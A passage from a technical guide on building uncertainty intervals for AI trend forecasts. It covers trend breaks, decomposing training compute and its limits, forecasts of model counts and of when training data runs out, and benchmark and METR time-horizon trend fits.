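Breaks hardly affect the interval for next year but account for most of its width eight years ahead. The chance of no break is 82% within one year and 45% within four. At shorter horizons the distribution has heavy tails, because most of the added variance comes from the minority of paths with an early or large break. A simulation that draws the dates and sizes of breaks represents these tails better than a normal distribution with the same variance.

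The values of λ and ω are mostly judgement. If a forecaster observes one break in nine years, a 90% confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.006 to 0.53 a year, and one break gives almost no information about ω. The choice of reference period matters just as much. Epoch AI's 2022 compute projection used 70 years of data and assumed that growth changed once, from a doubling time of about 20 months to one of about six. That suggests a λ of 0.014 and a shift of 0.42 OOM a year. With those values, the break term exceeds the random-walk variance only after 19 years. The ECI's reasoning and non-reasoning records together cover just over three years with one apparent break, which suggests a λ of about 0.3. If ω stays at 0.3 OOM a year, the break term then exceeds the random-walk variance in less than four years. A forecaster should publish the chosen values and show the interval for at least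 one alternative pair.

The next break may also be more likely to go in one direction than the other. For instance, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow as quickly. If the average shift is ν instead of zero, the centre of the forecast moves by λντ²/2 and ω² in the variance becomes ω² + ν². With ν = −0.1 OOM a year and λ = 0.2, the centre falls by 0.16 OOM at four years and 0.64 OOM at eight.

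The cubic term can count the same uncertainty twice. If the forecaster estimated K from a history that includes a break, the break has already made K larger. Breaks have also already widened any intervals based on hindcast errors from periods that include them, such as the errors Farmer and Lafond measured. The term is therefore best suited to a K estimated within periods of stable growth. Random jumps in level don't need it, since they add variance in proportion to τ, as ordinary shocks do.

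### Scenarios and uncertain break dates

A mixture of scenarios is often easier to explain than a break rate. A forecaster might give 70% weight to growth continuing at 0.65 OOM a year, 20% to an immediate fall to 0.3 and 10% to an immediate rise to 1.0. The standard deviation of growth across these scenarios is 0.19 OOM a year, which adds a variance of 0.0355τ². This variance is larger than the break term above at four years (0.57 compared with 0.38) but smaller at eight years (2.3 compared with 3.1).

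The two methods' intervals widen at different rates because the scenarios fix future growth at the start, whereas the break model allows it to change again. Scenarios let the forecaster attach a cause and a direction to each path, but they give no probability to anything the forecaster didn't think of. The scenario weights are as much a matter of judgement as λ and ω.

Another approach is to assume one particular break and treat its date as uncertain. Epoch AI's 2022 projection assumed that training compute would return to its slower historical growth, and weighted the possible dates using scenarios based on assumptions about hardware. In the pessimistic scenario, the cost of computation takes 12 years to fall tenfold, and fast growth lasts about eight more years. In the optimistic one, the same fall takes four years, specialised chips help further, and fast growth lasts about 18 more years.

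Epoch AI made the transition gradual. For a reversion date T, the weight on the fast growth rate in year t was

w(t) = exp[−(t − 2022)²/(2(T − 2022)²)],

and growth was a geometric average of the fast and slow rates with weights w and 1 − w. The accompanying description gives w as one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives 0.61, so the slowdown is slightly later than described.

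The resulting ranges widen quickly at first and more slowly later. They span 0.8 OOM for 2025, 2.8 for 2030, 5.4 for 2040, 7.1 for 2050 and 9.1 for 2080. Most of the early widening comes from not knowing when growth will slow. Once most simulated paths have slowed, they grow at similar rates. The range grows 3.3-fold from 2030 to 2080, while a standard deviation based only on the cubic term would grow almost 20-fold.

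Which pattern is more plausible depends on whether growth would become steady after the first break. The projection allows only a slowdown, followed by growth similar to Moore's law, the historical trend of steadily cheaper computation. Epoch AI itself considered Moore's law likely to break down in some important way over the following decades, which would make the later ranges too high. Random breaks avoid a fixed final growth rate, but over several decades they produce paths that no plausible budget could pay for.

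The speed of a transition affects the interval too. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) forecasts how far in advance Airbnb customers booked during the COVID-19 pandemic, using monthly shares of bookings by lead time in four regions. Katz compared a model without a break, one with an immediate change in March 2020, and one that estimated the timing and speed of an S-shaped change. Each model made 28 forecasts one month ahead.

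| Treatment of the break | Coverage of nominal 80% intervals |
|---|---|
| No break | 53.6% |
| Immediate change | 66.1% |
| Gradual change | 79.6% |

The central forecasts of the last two models were about equally accurate, so the models differed mostly in their intervals. The immediate model applied the whole shift from the first month, although customers were still changing their behaviour. Katz explains that its intervals were too narrow because they left out uncertainty about the path of the transition.

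The gradual model assumes that the change continues in one direction. In simulations where 80% of the shift later reversed, its 80% intervals' coverage of the underlying average shares fell to 72.9%. In a second application, where lengths of stay partly returned to their old pattern, the immediate model's coverage was slightly closer to 80% than the gradual model's. Katz also knew when the break began, but a forecaster of future AI trends does not.

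The speed of a change in growth can make a large difference to a forecast. If growth immediately rises by 0.3 OOM a year, the series is 1.2 OOM above its old path after four years, compared with 0.9 OOM if the rise phases in evenly over two years. A forecaster who is unsure about the speed can draw a transition length for each simulated break, along with the break's date and size.

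## Intervals for training compute and training data

A forecast based only on past training compute can't show how close the trend is to a limit on money or electricity. A forecaster can instead predict the quantities that determine a training run's compute, give each its own interval, and combine the results.

### The parts of a compute forecast

The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

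compute = spending on computing capacity × FLOP per second per dollar × share of the capacity given to the run × length of the run in seconds.

Epoch AI's model-count projection of May 2025 combined spending and share into one quantity, the cost of the cluster that trains the largest model. It starts from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its portion of server and network costs. At $34,000, the midpoint on a log scale, $3 billion buys 88,000 chips. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second for 100 days, the run uses 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The two figures aren't independent, because Epoch AI set the starting cost to match leading clusters such as the one that trained Grok-3.

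Growth rates add on a log scale. The median scenario uses a spending trend of about 3 times a year, price-performance growth of 1.3 times and run-length growth of 1.13 times, which add up to 0.48 + 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.64 OOM a year. This necessarily matches the observed growth in compute, because Epoch AI derived the spending trend from the other trends. However, the scenario doesn't sustain that spending trend, since going from $3 billion to the assumed $200 billion in 2030 takes growth of only 2.3 times a year.

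Later data can update each part separately. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts recent growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year, which would add 0.06 OOM a year to the scenario if spending stayed the same.

The growth rates of the components should also multiply to the observed total. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute since 2018 to more chips per cluster (1.7 times a year), longer runs (1.5 times) and faster chips (1.4 times). Together these give 3.6 times a year, but Epoch AI finds growth of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. The figures needn't agree, because they cover different periods and models, but compounded over four years they differ by almost a factor of four.

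The share given to one run is the hardest part to observe. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers use a lot of compute to experiment with training methods before they commit to a large run. A developer's capacity can therefore grow quickly while its largest run does not. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced estimates of how the largest developers divide their compute between research, training and inference (running finished models). These estimates should make the share easier to forecast.

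### How the uncertainties combine

If the errors in the parts are independent, their variances on the log scale add. The example below is for a forecast four years ahead and uses standard deviations chosen by judgement.

| Part | Expected growth | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on capacity | 1.5 OOM | 0.40 OOM | 60% |
| Price-performance | 0.7 OOM | 0.15 OOM | 8% |
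| Run length | 0.2 OOM | 0.15 OOM | 8% |
| Share given to one run | 0.2 OOM | 0.25 OOM | 23% |
| Total | 2.6 OOM | 0.52 OOM | |

The variances sum to 0.2675, so the total standard deviation is 0.52. Adding the standard deviations directly would give 0.95, which is correct only if the errors in all four parts always go in the same direction. Spending is the largest source of uncertainty. Halving its standard deviation would narrow the total interval by 26%, while halving the one for price-performance would narrow it by 3%.

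If the errors are correlated, each pair of parts adds another term to the variance:

2 × ρ × σ1 × σ2,

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors and σ1 and σ2 are their standard deviations.

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the total | 90% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 OOM | 0.85 OOM (×7.1) |
| −0.5 between spending and price-performance | 0.46 OOM | 0.75 OOM (×5.6) |
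| 0.5 between spending and share | 0.61 OOM | 1.00 OOM (×9.9) |
| 0.5 between all pairs | 0.76 OOM | 1.26 OOM (×18) |

Either sign is plausible. A boom in spending could push up chip prices, which would partly offset the extra money. It could also make developers willing to risk more of their capacity on one run. Epoch AI notes that high investment might speed up hardware improvement, and that this might shorten runs, but it did not model these links explicitly.

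In Epoch AI's estimate of chip speed, peak speed and utilisation (the share of the peak that training achieves) have a strong negative correlation. The H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 20% to 60%. The starting value could represent 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation or 8-bit arithmetic at 25%, since both give the same useful speed. Drawing peak speed and utilisation independently would exaggerate the uncertainty in their product.

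The illustration's 90% half-width of 0.85 OOM is narrower than the 1.39 OOM that the random walk gave for the example series at the same forecast horizon. The width follows directly from the assumed standard deviations, so it is not evidence that the decomposition forecasts better. A forecaster can test those assumptions with hindcasts built from the same parts.

### Limits on the upper side

Spending can stop growing at any time, but there are limits to how fast compute can grow, so the interval's upper and lower sides behave differently.

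The length of training runs has a fairly clear limit. Epoch AI assumes a maximum of about nine months because it expects developers to time runs for the best performance per dollar. Going from 100 days to nine months adds 0.44 orders of magnitude to training compute, and run length adds nothing after that.

Developers' share of the world's computing capacity is limited too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their combined share can grow by at most 0.5 to 0.7 OOM. Total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That is 0.52 OOM a year, compared with 0.7 for frontier training compute, and the difference has to come from longer runs or a larger share. Together, these two can grow by about 1.0 to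 1.1 OOM more, enough to cover the difference for five or six years if each run keeps its present share of its developer's capacity.

The room could run out sooner. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is now growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. If this continues, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate. The difference in growth rates would then be 0.3 OOM a year, and the room would last three or four years. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, further scaling "would require an economic transformation" once leading developers have increased their share.

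Power limits the total as well. Epoch AI calculated that training all the models in its scenarios in 2030 would require about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one, while it expected all AI use worldwide to reach about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI had already lowered its assumed cost for the largest cluster because the power demand seemed too high. It halved the aggressive scenario's figure to $1 trillion and cut the median scenario's by a third, to $200 billion, but left the conservative scenario at $30 billion. The top of the range therefore fell by 0.30 OOM, an adjustment that could not have come from past trends.

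A simulation can include such a limit by drawing each part at random and cutting off any value above the limit. Suppose, in the illustration above, that power and capital prevent spending from growing by more than 1.8 OOM in four years. The 90% interval for compute then narrows from 1.75 to 3.45 OOM above today's level to 1.75 to 3.26 OOM. The median barely moves, but the upper end falls from about 2,800 to 1,800 times today's compute. If the limit is uncertain, the forecaster can draw it at random too, which restores part of the upper tail.

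### Two forecasts of model counts

Regulators who set compute thresholds need to know how many models will exceed them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81 and a nominal level of 90%. They simulated the future 1,000 times in four steps:

1. Increase the total compute used for AI by about 4.1 times a year, with random variation.
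2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Give the largest model between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. Divide the compute among size bands, with each band receiving roughly ten times as much as the next smaller one, and draw models until each band's compute is used up.

The interval covers uncertainty about growth, the largest model's share and the division among model sizes, but it leaves out some of the disagreement about growth. The growth rate of 4.1 times a year is an average of 3.4 from another forecast, with three quarters of the weight, and 6.3 from the historical data, with one quarter. Kumar and Manning then added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The historical estimate is more than four standard deviations above the average, so the simulation almost never produces growth that high. Drawing one of the two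 estimates at random in each simulation would have preserved the disagreement.

The count depends strongly on the largest model's share. In Kumar and Manning's simplified example, raising that share from 5% to 50% cuts the number of average models that fit in each size band from 56 to 5. They acknowledge that they often have only six historical data points for calibrating such parameters. The range between the smallest and largest of six independent values would contain a seventh only 71% of the time. Kumar and Manning extended the range down to 5%, below any value they observed, but that extension was a judgement.

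Their appendices show how the forecast changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Nine-tenths of the weight on slower growth | 34 | 64 | 123 |
| Equal weight on both growth estimates | 58 | 101 | 189 |
| 70% to 90% of compute used for training | 59 | 105 | 183 |
| More compute for smaller models | 63 | 113 | 196 |

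The whole table spans 34 to 196 models, a factor of 5.8, while the baseline interval spans a factor of 3.3. The database includes only notable models, which biases the count downwards, especially for models far below the frontier. Kumar and Manning offer the last row as a possible correction, but are unsure how large the adjustment should be.

Kumar and Manning also applied the model to the years 2020–2023, and all the observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals. They had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this test can't show how well it predicts new years, though they call the result considerable evidence for the forecast. The count for the end of 2024 is only a slightly better test, because they had already set the size of that year's largest AI model to its known value. The forecast was 18 to 27 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24.

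Epoch AI made its own forecast a month later, using largely the same database. Its central estimate was about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, near the upper limit of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2027, which was 27 to 81 with a median of 47. Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because training compute grows faster in its median scenario, by a factor of 4.6 a year.

Historical data only weakly constrain forecasts of another input, the number of notable models per year. Epoch AI's median scenario continues exponential growth of 18% a year and reaches 162 models in 2030. In its conservative scenario, the annual count rises by three or four each year and reaches 68. Linear growth fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better, but exponential growth fits better when the data start in 2000.

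The main source of uncertainty in Epoch AI's projection also changes with the forecast horizon. At first, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many developers train models near the frontier. By 2030, the frontier is far above 10^26 FLOP in every scenario, so the number of developers near it hardly matters, and the total number of models matters more.

Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its forecasting method on past data. Forecasts of the number of new models in 2024 were off by 5 on average when they used data up to 2022 and by 8.5 when they used data up to 2019. In this test, Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending and hardware, so the errors are of little use for judging the intervals for those two inputs.

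### Comparing the forecasts with outcomes

In July 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's 2022 projection had given a range of 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 FLOP for 2025. Grok 4's training compute was 3.6 times the upper limit and 6 times the central value. The range did not account for scatter among individual record runs, but the miss was large enough to suggest that growth was also faster than the projection allowed.

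If the record had grown 5 times over the following year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, but the largest known run was still Grok 4. Developers may have used a smaller share of their compute for any single run, or trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. A forecast of the largest run can therefore resolve differently from a forecast of the largest publicly known run.

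The actual model counts are uncertain too. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, in a list whose newest entries date from mid-2025, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The true number at the time could have been from about 33 to 55, and some of the 33 are speculative. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64, so their forecast would be hard to score even if the list were up to date.

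When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Above 10^26 FLOP, the list has numerical estimates for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model may be below the threshold.

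### From a value to a date

Many questions about compute concern when it will reach some level. A forecaster can answer them with the same model, but the interval for the date has a different shape from the interval for the value.

Suppose compute follows a random walk with a known growth rate of μ = 0.65 OOM a year and yearly shocks of K = 0.3 OOM, and the threshold is a = 2 OOM above the latest value. If the path is continuous, the time of the first crossing follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, with

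- mean = a/μ = 2/0.65 = 3.1 years
- standard deviation = √(aK²/μ³) = 0.8 years.

In the second formula, the shocks over 3.1 years add up to a standard deviation of 0.3 × √3.1 = 0.53 OOM. At 0.65 OOM a year, compute takes 0.8 years to grow by that much.

The 90% interval runs from 1.9 to 4.6 years, with a median of 3.0. It extends further above the median than below it because a series that falls behind is also exposed to more shocks before it crosses the threshold.

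A forecaster can get nearly the same dates from a chart of value intervals by reading across at the threshold instead of up from a date. The upper limit of the band crosses the threshold first and gives the early date, and the lower limit gives the late one. These dates are slightly too late because the series may cross the threshold and then fall back. After 3.1 years, the series has a 50% chance of being above the threshold, but a 55% chance of having been above it at some point. The 55% figure is the relevant one for the largest training run to date.

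Uncertainty about the growth rate moves the late end of the crossing-time interval more than the early end. Ignoring shocks, the wait is the distance to the threshold divided by the growth rate. Growth half as fast as expected doubles the wait, but growth 50% faster than expected shortens it by only a third. The table averages the crossing times over a normal distribution for the growth rate, still centred on 0.65 OOM a year. The second row uses a standard deviation of 0.11, which is the standard error for the eight yearly changes in the example series.

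| Standard error of growth | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Chance of never crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 4.6 years | 0 |
| 0.11 OOM a year | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 5.1 years | Negligible |
| 0.30 OOM a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 13 years | 1.3% |

The median stays the same while the 95th percentile almost triples. In the last row, the growth rate has a 1.5% chance of being negative, and most paths with negative growth never reach the threshold. This makes the average crossing time infinite, so the forecaster should report percentiles instead of the average.

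Limits on growth can make it much more likely that compute never crosses the threshold. If there is a 10% chance that a shortage of power or money stops growth below the threshold, the crossing date has no 95th percentile, so its 90% interval has no upper end. Uncertainty about when the growth trend will change similarly lengthens the late side of the interval.

### Dates from the training-cost study

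Epoch AI used this conversion in its 2023 study of training costs to forecast when the most expensive run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US gross domestic product in 2021. The calculation was

year = starting year + distance to the threshold ÷ growth rate.

| Basis | Growth, OOM a year (90% interval) | Year reached (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| $3.27 million in mid-2022, trend of all systems | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | 2032 (2031 to 2036) |
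| $3.27 million in mid-2022, trend of large-scale systems | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 2047 (2035 to 2071) |
| $380 million in 2025, growth adjusted by judgement | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 2040 (2033 to 2062) |

In the last row, the growth interval is symmetric, but the date interval runs from seven years before the central forecast to 22 years after it. The first two rows start from the same system, Google's Minerva, yet their intervals barely overlap, so the choice of trend matters more than the uncertainty within either trend. The researcher thought outliers such as AlphaGo Zero, which cost 3.7 OOM more than the trend for its date, made the later growth of large systems look slow.

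The intervals in the first two rows cover only uncertainty in the fitted growth rate, not error in Minerva's estimated cost, yearly shocks or any later break in the trend. The researcher allowed for errors in the compute estimates by multiplying each one by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, but this hardly changed the growth rate, since independent errors mostly cancel over 124 systems. A mistake in the assumed hardware life (two years) or speed (35% of peak) would instead shift every cost.

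Soon after publication, the researcher removed extrapolations from plots to avoid implying that they were reliable predictions. The revised summary also presented the dates as results of different assumptions.

The starting cost in the last row looks accurate so far. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster that trained Grok-3 cost $4 billion. Assuming the study's two-year hardware life, a 100-day run accounts for 14% of that, or about $550 million. This is within the study's 2025 interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, and far above the $60 million given by simple extrapolation. The growth rate looks less accurate. Epoch AI reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 (0.54 OOM) a year, well above the judgement-based interval of 0.1 to 0.3 OOM.

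If this growth continued from $550 million, a run would cost $233 billion around 2030, before the interval in the last row begins. But at the same run length, the cluster would have to cost $1.7 trillion, more than Epoch AI assumed even in its aggressive scenario. Cost growth will probably have to slow before costs reach the threshold, so the later dates in the interval remain plausible.

### When training text runs out

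*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts when training datasets will reach the size of the available stock of public human-written text. Unlike the fixed thresholds in the forecasts above, this stock is itself uncertain. A later revision of the paper uses data up to 2024.

The estimate of text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, combines three quantities. The last column gives each quantity's share of the variance on a log scale, calculated from the intervals.

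| Quantity | Median | 95% interval | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion | 87% |
| Bytes of text per page | 7,000 | 6,100 to 8,200 | 1% |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 | 12% |

Adding the variances gives a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 14 times the lower one. The published interval runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, a factor of 16, with a median of 510 trillion. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages, so better data on page length would hardly narrow the interval.

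Villalobos and colleagues then estimated that developers can use 10% to 40% of the text without significantly harming performance, and that repeating the text during training is equivalent to having 3 to 5 times as much data. At the midpoints on a log scale (20% and 3.9 times), these two adjustments nearly cancel and leave about 400 trillion effective tokens.

The paper estimates growth in use from a line fitted to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models. The line rises by 0.38 OOM a year, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.48. The largest datasets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, 1.6 OOM below the effective stock. At 0.38 OOM a year, datasets would reach the size of the stock in 4.2 years, or 2028, which is also the paper's median. The stock grows by an estimated 0% to 10% a year, too slowly to change this date much.

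The paper's full range for when the stock will be fully used is 2026 to 2032. Villalobos and colleagues don't give this range a probability, but they say that full use becomes "very likely" by 2032. The range is fairly narrow, even though the stock could be about five times larger or smaller than the central estimate, because use grows exponentially and increases fivefold in 1.8 years. The uncertainty in growth alone would put the date between about 2027 and 2030.

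Half of the paper's projection continues the past trend in dataset sizes. The other half calculates dataset size from Epoch AI's 2022 compute projection, using a scaling law under which the most efficient dataset size grows with the square root of compute. That compute projection was 0.8 OOM too low for the record run of 2025. An underestimate of this size makes the projected dataset 0.4 OOM too small and the projected date about a year too late.

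Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports a more recent estimate, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, that language-model datasets double about every eight months. That rate is 0.45 OOM a year, near the top of the 95% interval, and would also shorten the wait, from 4.2 to 3.6 years.

The date also depends on how developers train their models. Many use more data than the scaling law recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using five times as many tokens per parameter would bring the date forward by about a year. Using text from private messages and closed social media platforms could delay it by about a year and a half, but would raise serious privacy problems, and much of that text is of low quality.

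### What counts as training data

The forecast covers only the stock of human-written text, and developers can train models without using more of it. The number of unique human-written tokens, the number of tokens a model processes and the effective amount of data can therefore grow at different rates, so a forecaster has to choose which of the three to forecast.

When training data is repeated, a model processes more tokens than the dataset contains. A model that sees 10 trillion unique tokens four times processes 40 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues use experiments by Muennighoff and others to convert repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of new text, with each pass adding less than the one before. Their estimate of the effective stock already includes the gain from repetition, so adding repetition to it would count that gain twice.

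Models can generate synthetic data, which makes the stock of training data depend on compute. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. If such text were as useful as human writing, there would be no fixed limit for datasets to reach. Villalobos and colleagues review mixed evidence on its usefulness. Repeatedly training on a model's own output can make later output more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games.

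Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of checkable tasks, so the supply of those tasks and the compute for attempting them matter more than the stock of text. A run can use much more compute without a larger text dataset, so the square-root rule no longer relates compute to dataset size. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP had all gone to conventional training, the rule would imply about 40 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. Any compute xAI spent on reinforcement learning reduces that figure.

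Better data efficiency could also delay the date. If developers needed 0.2 OOM less data each year for the same result and reduced their use accordingly, growth in data use would fall from 0.38 to 0.18 OOM a year, and the date would move from 4.2 to 8.9 years after 2024. They might instead keep increasing their data use at the original rate to build better models, which would leave the date unchanged.

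By 2025, Epoch AI considered it unlikely that the stock of public text would limit AI scaling through 2030, and expected power and chip production to be tighter constraints. This is compatible with a median of 2028 for full use of the text, because developers could continue scaling with other data. A forecaster who uses the exhaustion date to predict when compute growth will slow also needs to estimate how well other data can replace public text. The 2026 to 2032 range doesn't include that uncertainty.

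## Intervals for capability measures

FLOP and tokens are shared units, but evaluators design the scales for capability scores. The choice of scale affects both the shape of the trend and how the interval around it changes with the forecast horizon.

### Scores with an upper limit

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly. Scores near 100% have little room to differ, so an interval in percentage points has to narrow there. A straight line fitted to the percentages doesn't account for this narrowing.

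Suppose the best scores on an invented benchmark in five successive years are 22%, 35%, 56%, 66% and 85%. A forecaster can fit the trend line directly to these percentages, or fit it to their log odds (also called logits), ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the results back to percentages. The table gives the central forecast and the 90% interval for each method.

| Forecast horizon | Line fitted to percentages | Line fitted to log odds |
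|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.9% (90.7% to 109.1%) | 91.2% (85.8% to 94.6%) |
| 2 years | 115.6% (105.0% to 126.2%) | 95.5% (92.0% to 97.5%) |

The first method gives an impossible interval after two years. The second method's interval widens from 1.07 to 1.24 in log-odds but narrows from 8.8 to 5.5 percentage points. The uncertainty is still considerable, since the forecast share of wrong answers ranges from 2.5% to 8%.

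Measurement error also varies with the score. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of a score is 5 points at 50% and 2.2 points at 95%. On the log-odds scale, it is 0.20 at 50% and 0.46 at 95%. A fit to log odds should therefore give less weight to scores near 0% or 100%.

Benchmark scores may have a floor above 0% and a ceiling below 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and that faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%. The forecaster can replace p/(1 − p) with (p − floor)/(ceiling − p). If the ceiling in the example were 95%, the central forecast for two years ahead would be unreachable.

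### Scales without an upper limit

Neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI has an upper limit. Forecasters usually take the logarithm of the time horizon. The ECI's unit is arbitrary, because dividing every capability and difficulty by a constant and multiplying every benchmark's slope by the same constant leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

The ECI also assumes a logistic curve, under which equal steps in capability produce equal changes in a benchmark's log odds. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others, which could bend a straight trend and change where the scatter looks largest.

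An interval can also look much wider after conversion to another scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used an early version of the index, on which GPT-5 scored 2.65. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, that interval becomes 1.35 to 2.01 units, which looks fairly narrow. The paper converts capability C to a METR time horizon in minutes with

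time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

so the same range of growth spans a factor of 11 in time horizon.

The paper forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Applying the conversion to the growth-rate interval would instead give about 6 to 64 weeks around the same centre. Both calculations should also include the scatter around the conversion line, since the line explains 85% of the variance in log time horizons.

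### A trend fit with METR's published errors

METR (2026) gave Time Horizon 1.1 estimates for seven systems in its January table. The width of each 95% interval in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit. Dividing this width by 3.92 gives an approximate standard error.

| System and release date | Time horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Width in doublings | Standard error in doublings |
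|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 2.1 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | 2.2 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 (32 to 106) | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 (74 to 201) | 1.4 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 101 (58 to 170) | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 (117 to 480) | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 320 (170 to 729) | 2.1 | 0.54 |

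Interval widths show no steady trend with date. They depend on the tasks in the suite as well as on the system. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. A regression of width on date would not account for this effect or for the widening expected once systems' capabilities exceed the range the suite can measure.

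The known-error model from the discussion of dispersion regression suits these data. It gives each log time horizon a variance of τ² + s², where s is its standard error in the table and τ is the scatter among the systems themselves. One way to choose τ is to raise it until the squared residuals, each divided by its total variance, add up to the number of systems minus two.

For these seven systems, τ is estimated at 0.28 doublings, or a factor of 1.2. The residuals from an ordinary regression have a standard deviation of 0.60 doublings, so measurement error could account for most of the apparent scatter. However, seven points are too few to estimate τ precisely, and its 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.4 doublings.

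The fitted line rises by 2.64 doublings a year, or one doubling every 139 days (90% interval 117 to 171 days). Extending it to early September 2026, about nine months after the last observation, gives a time horizon of 20 hours. The 90% interval is 10 to 43 hours for a new system's true time horizon and 7 to 57 hours for the value METR would publish, assuming a measurement error of 0.5 doublings. In the forecast of the published value, measurement error contributes 46% of the variance, uncertainty about the line 39% and scatter among systems 15%. The calculation leaves out breaks in the trend and accumulating shocks, and it uses values from before METR's March correction.

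It also treats the measurement errors as independent, although all the systems attempt the same tasks. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, much of the error would shift the whole line up or down, and the standard error of the slope would fall from 0.25 to 0.20 doublings a year.

More realistically, systems of similar ability share errors, because the same tasks determine where their success rates cross 50%. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 for the two versions of GPT-4, 0.5 among the five systems from 2025 and zero between the two groups, the standard error of the slope rises to 0.31. The 90% interval for the true time horizon in September then widens from a factor of 2.1 either side of the centre to a factor of 2.7.

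A forecaster with the task-level data can account for these correlations without guessing them, by repeatedly drawing one random set of tasks and refitting every system and the trend to that set. Each repetition preserves any error the systems share.

### Four curves for the same data

A straight line is only one way to extend METR's data. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared four curves using item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. The model has the same form as the ECI's, with individual tasks in place of benchmarks. Each task has its own difficulty and slope, where the slope measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones.

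METR's standard model treats tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss instead let average difficulty rise with the logarithm of human completion time and added a random component for each task. This component was so large that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

Moss modelled ability as following one of four curves over time, with some random variation between systems. Moss estimated the curve, the abilities and the task difficulties together, so the forecast includes the uncertainty in the abilities. The data were Time Horizon 1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. Moss uses 125 years because it is a possible threshold for the "Automated Coder" in the AI Futures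 model.

| Curve for ability | Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
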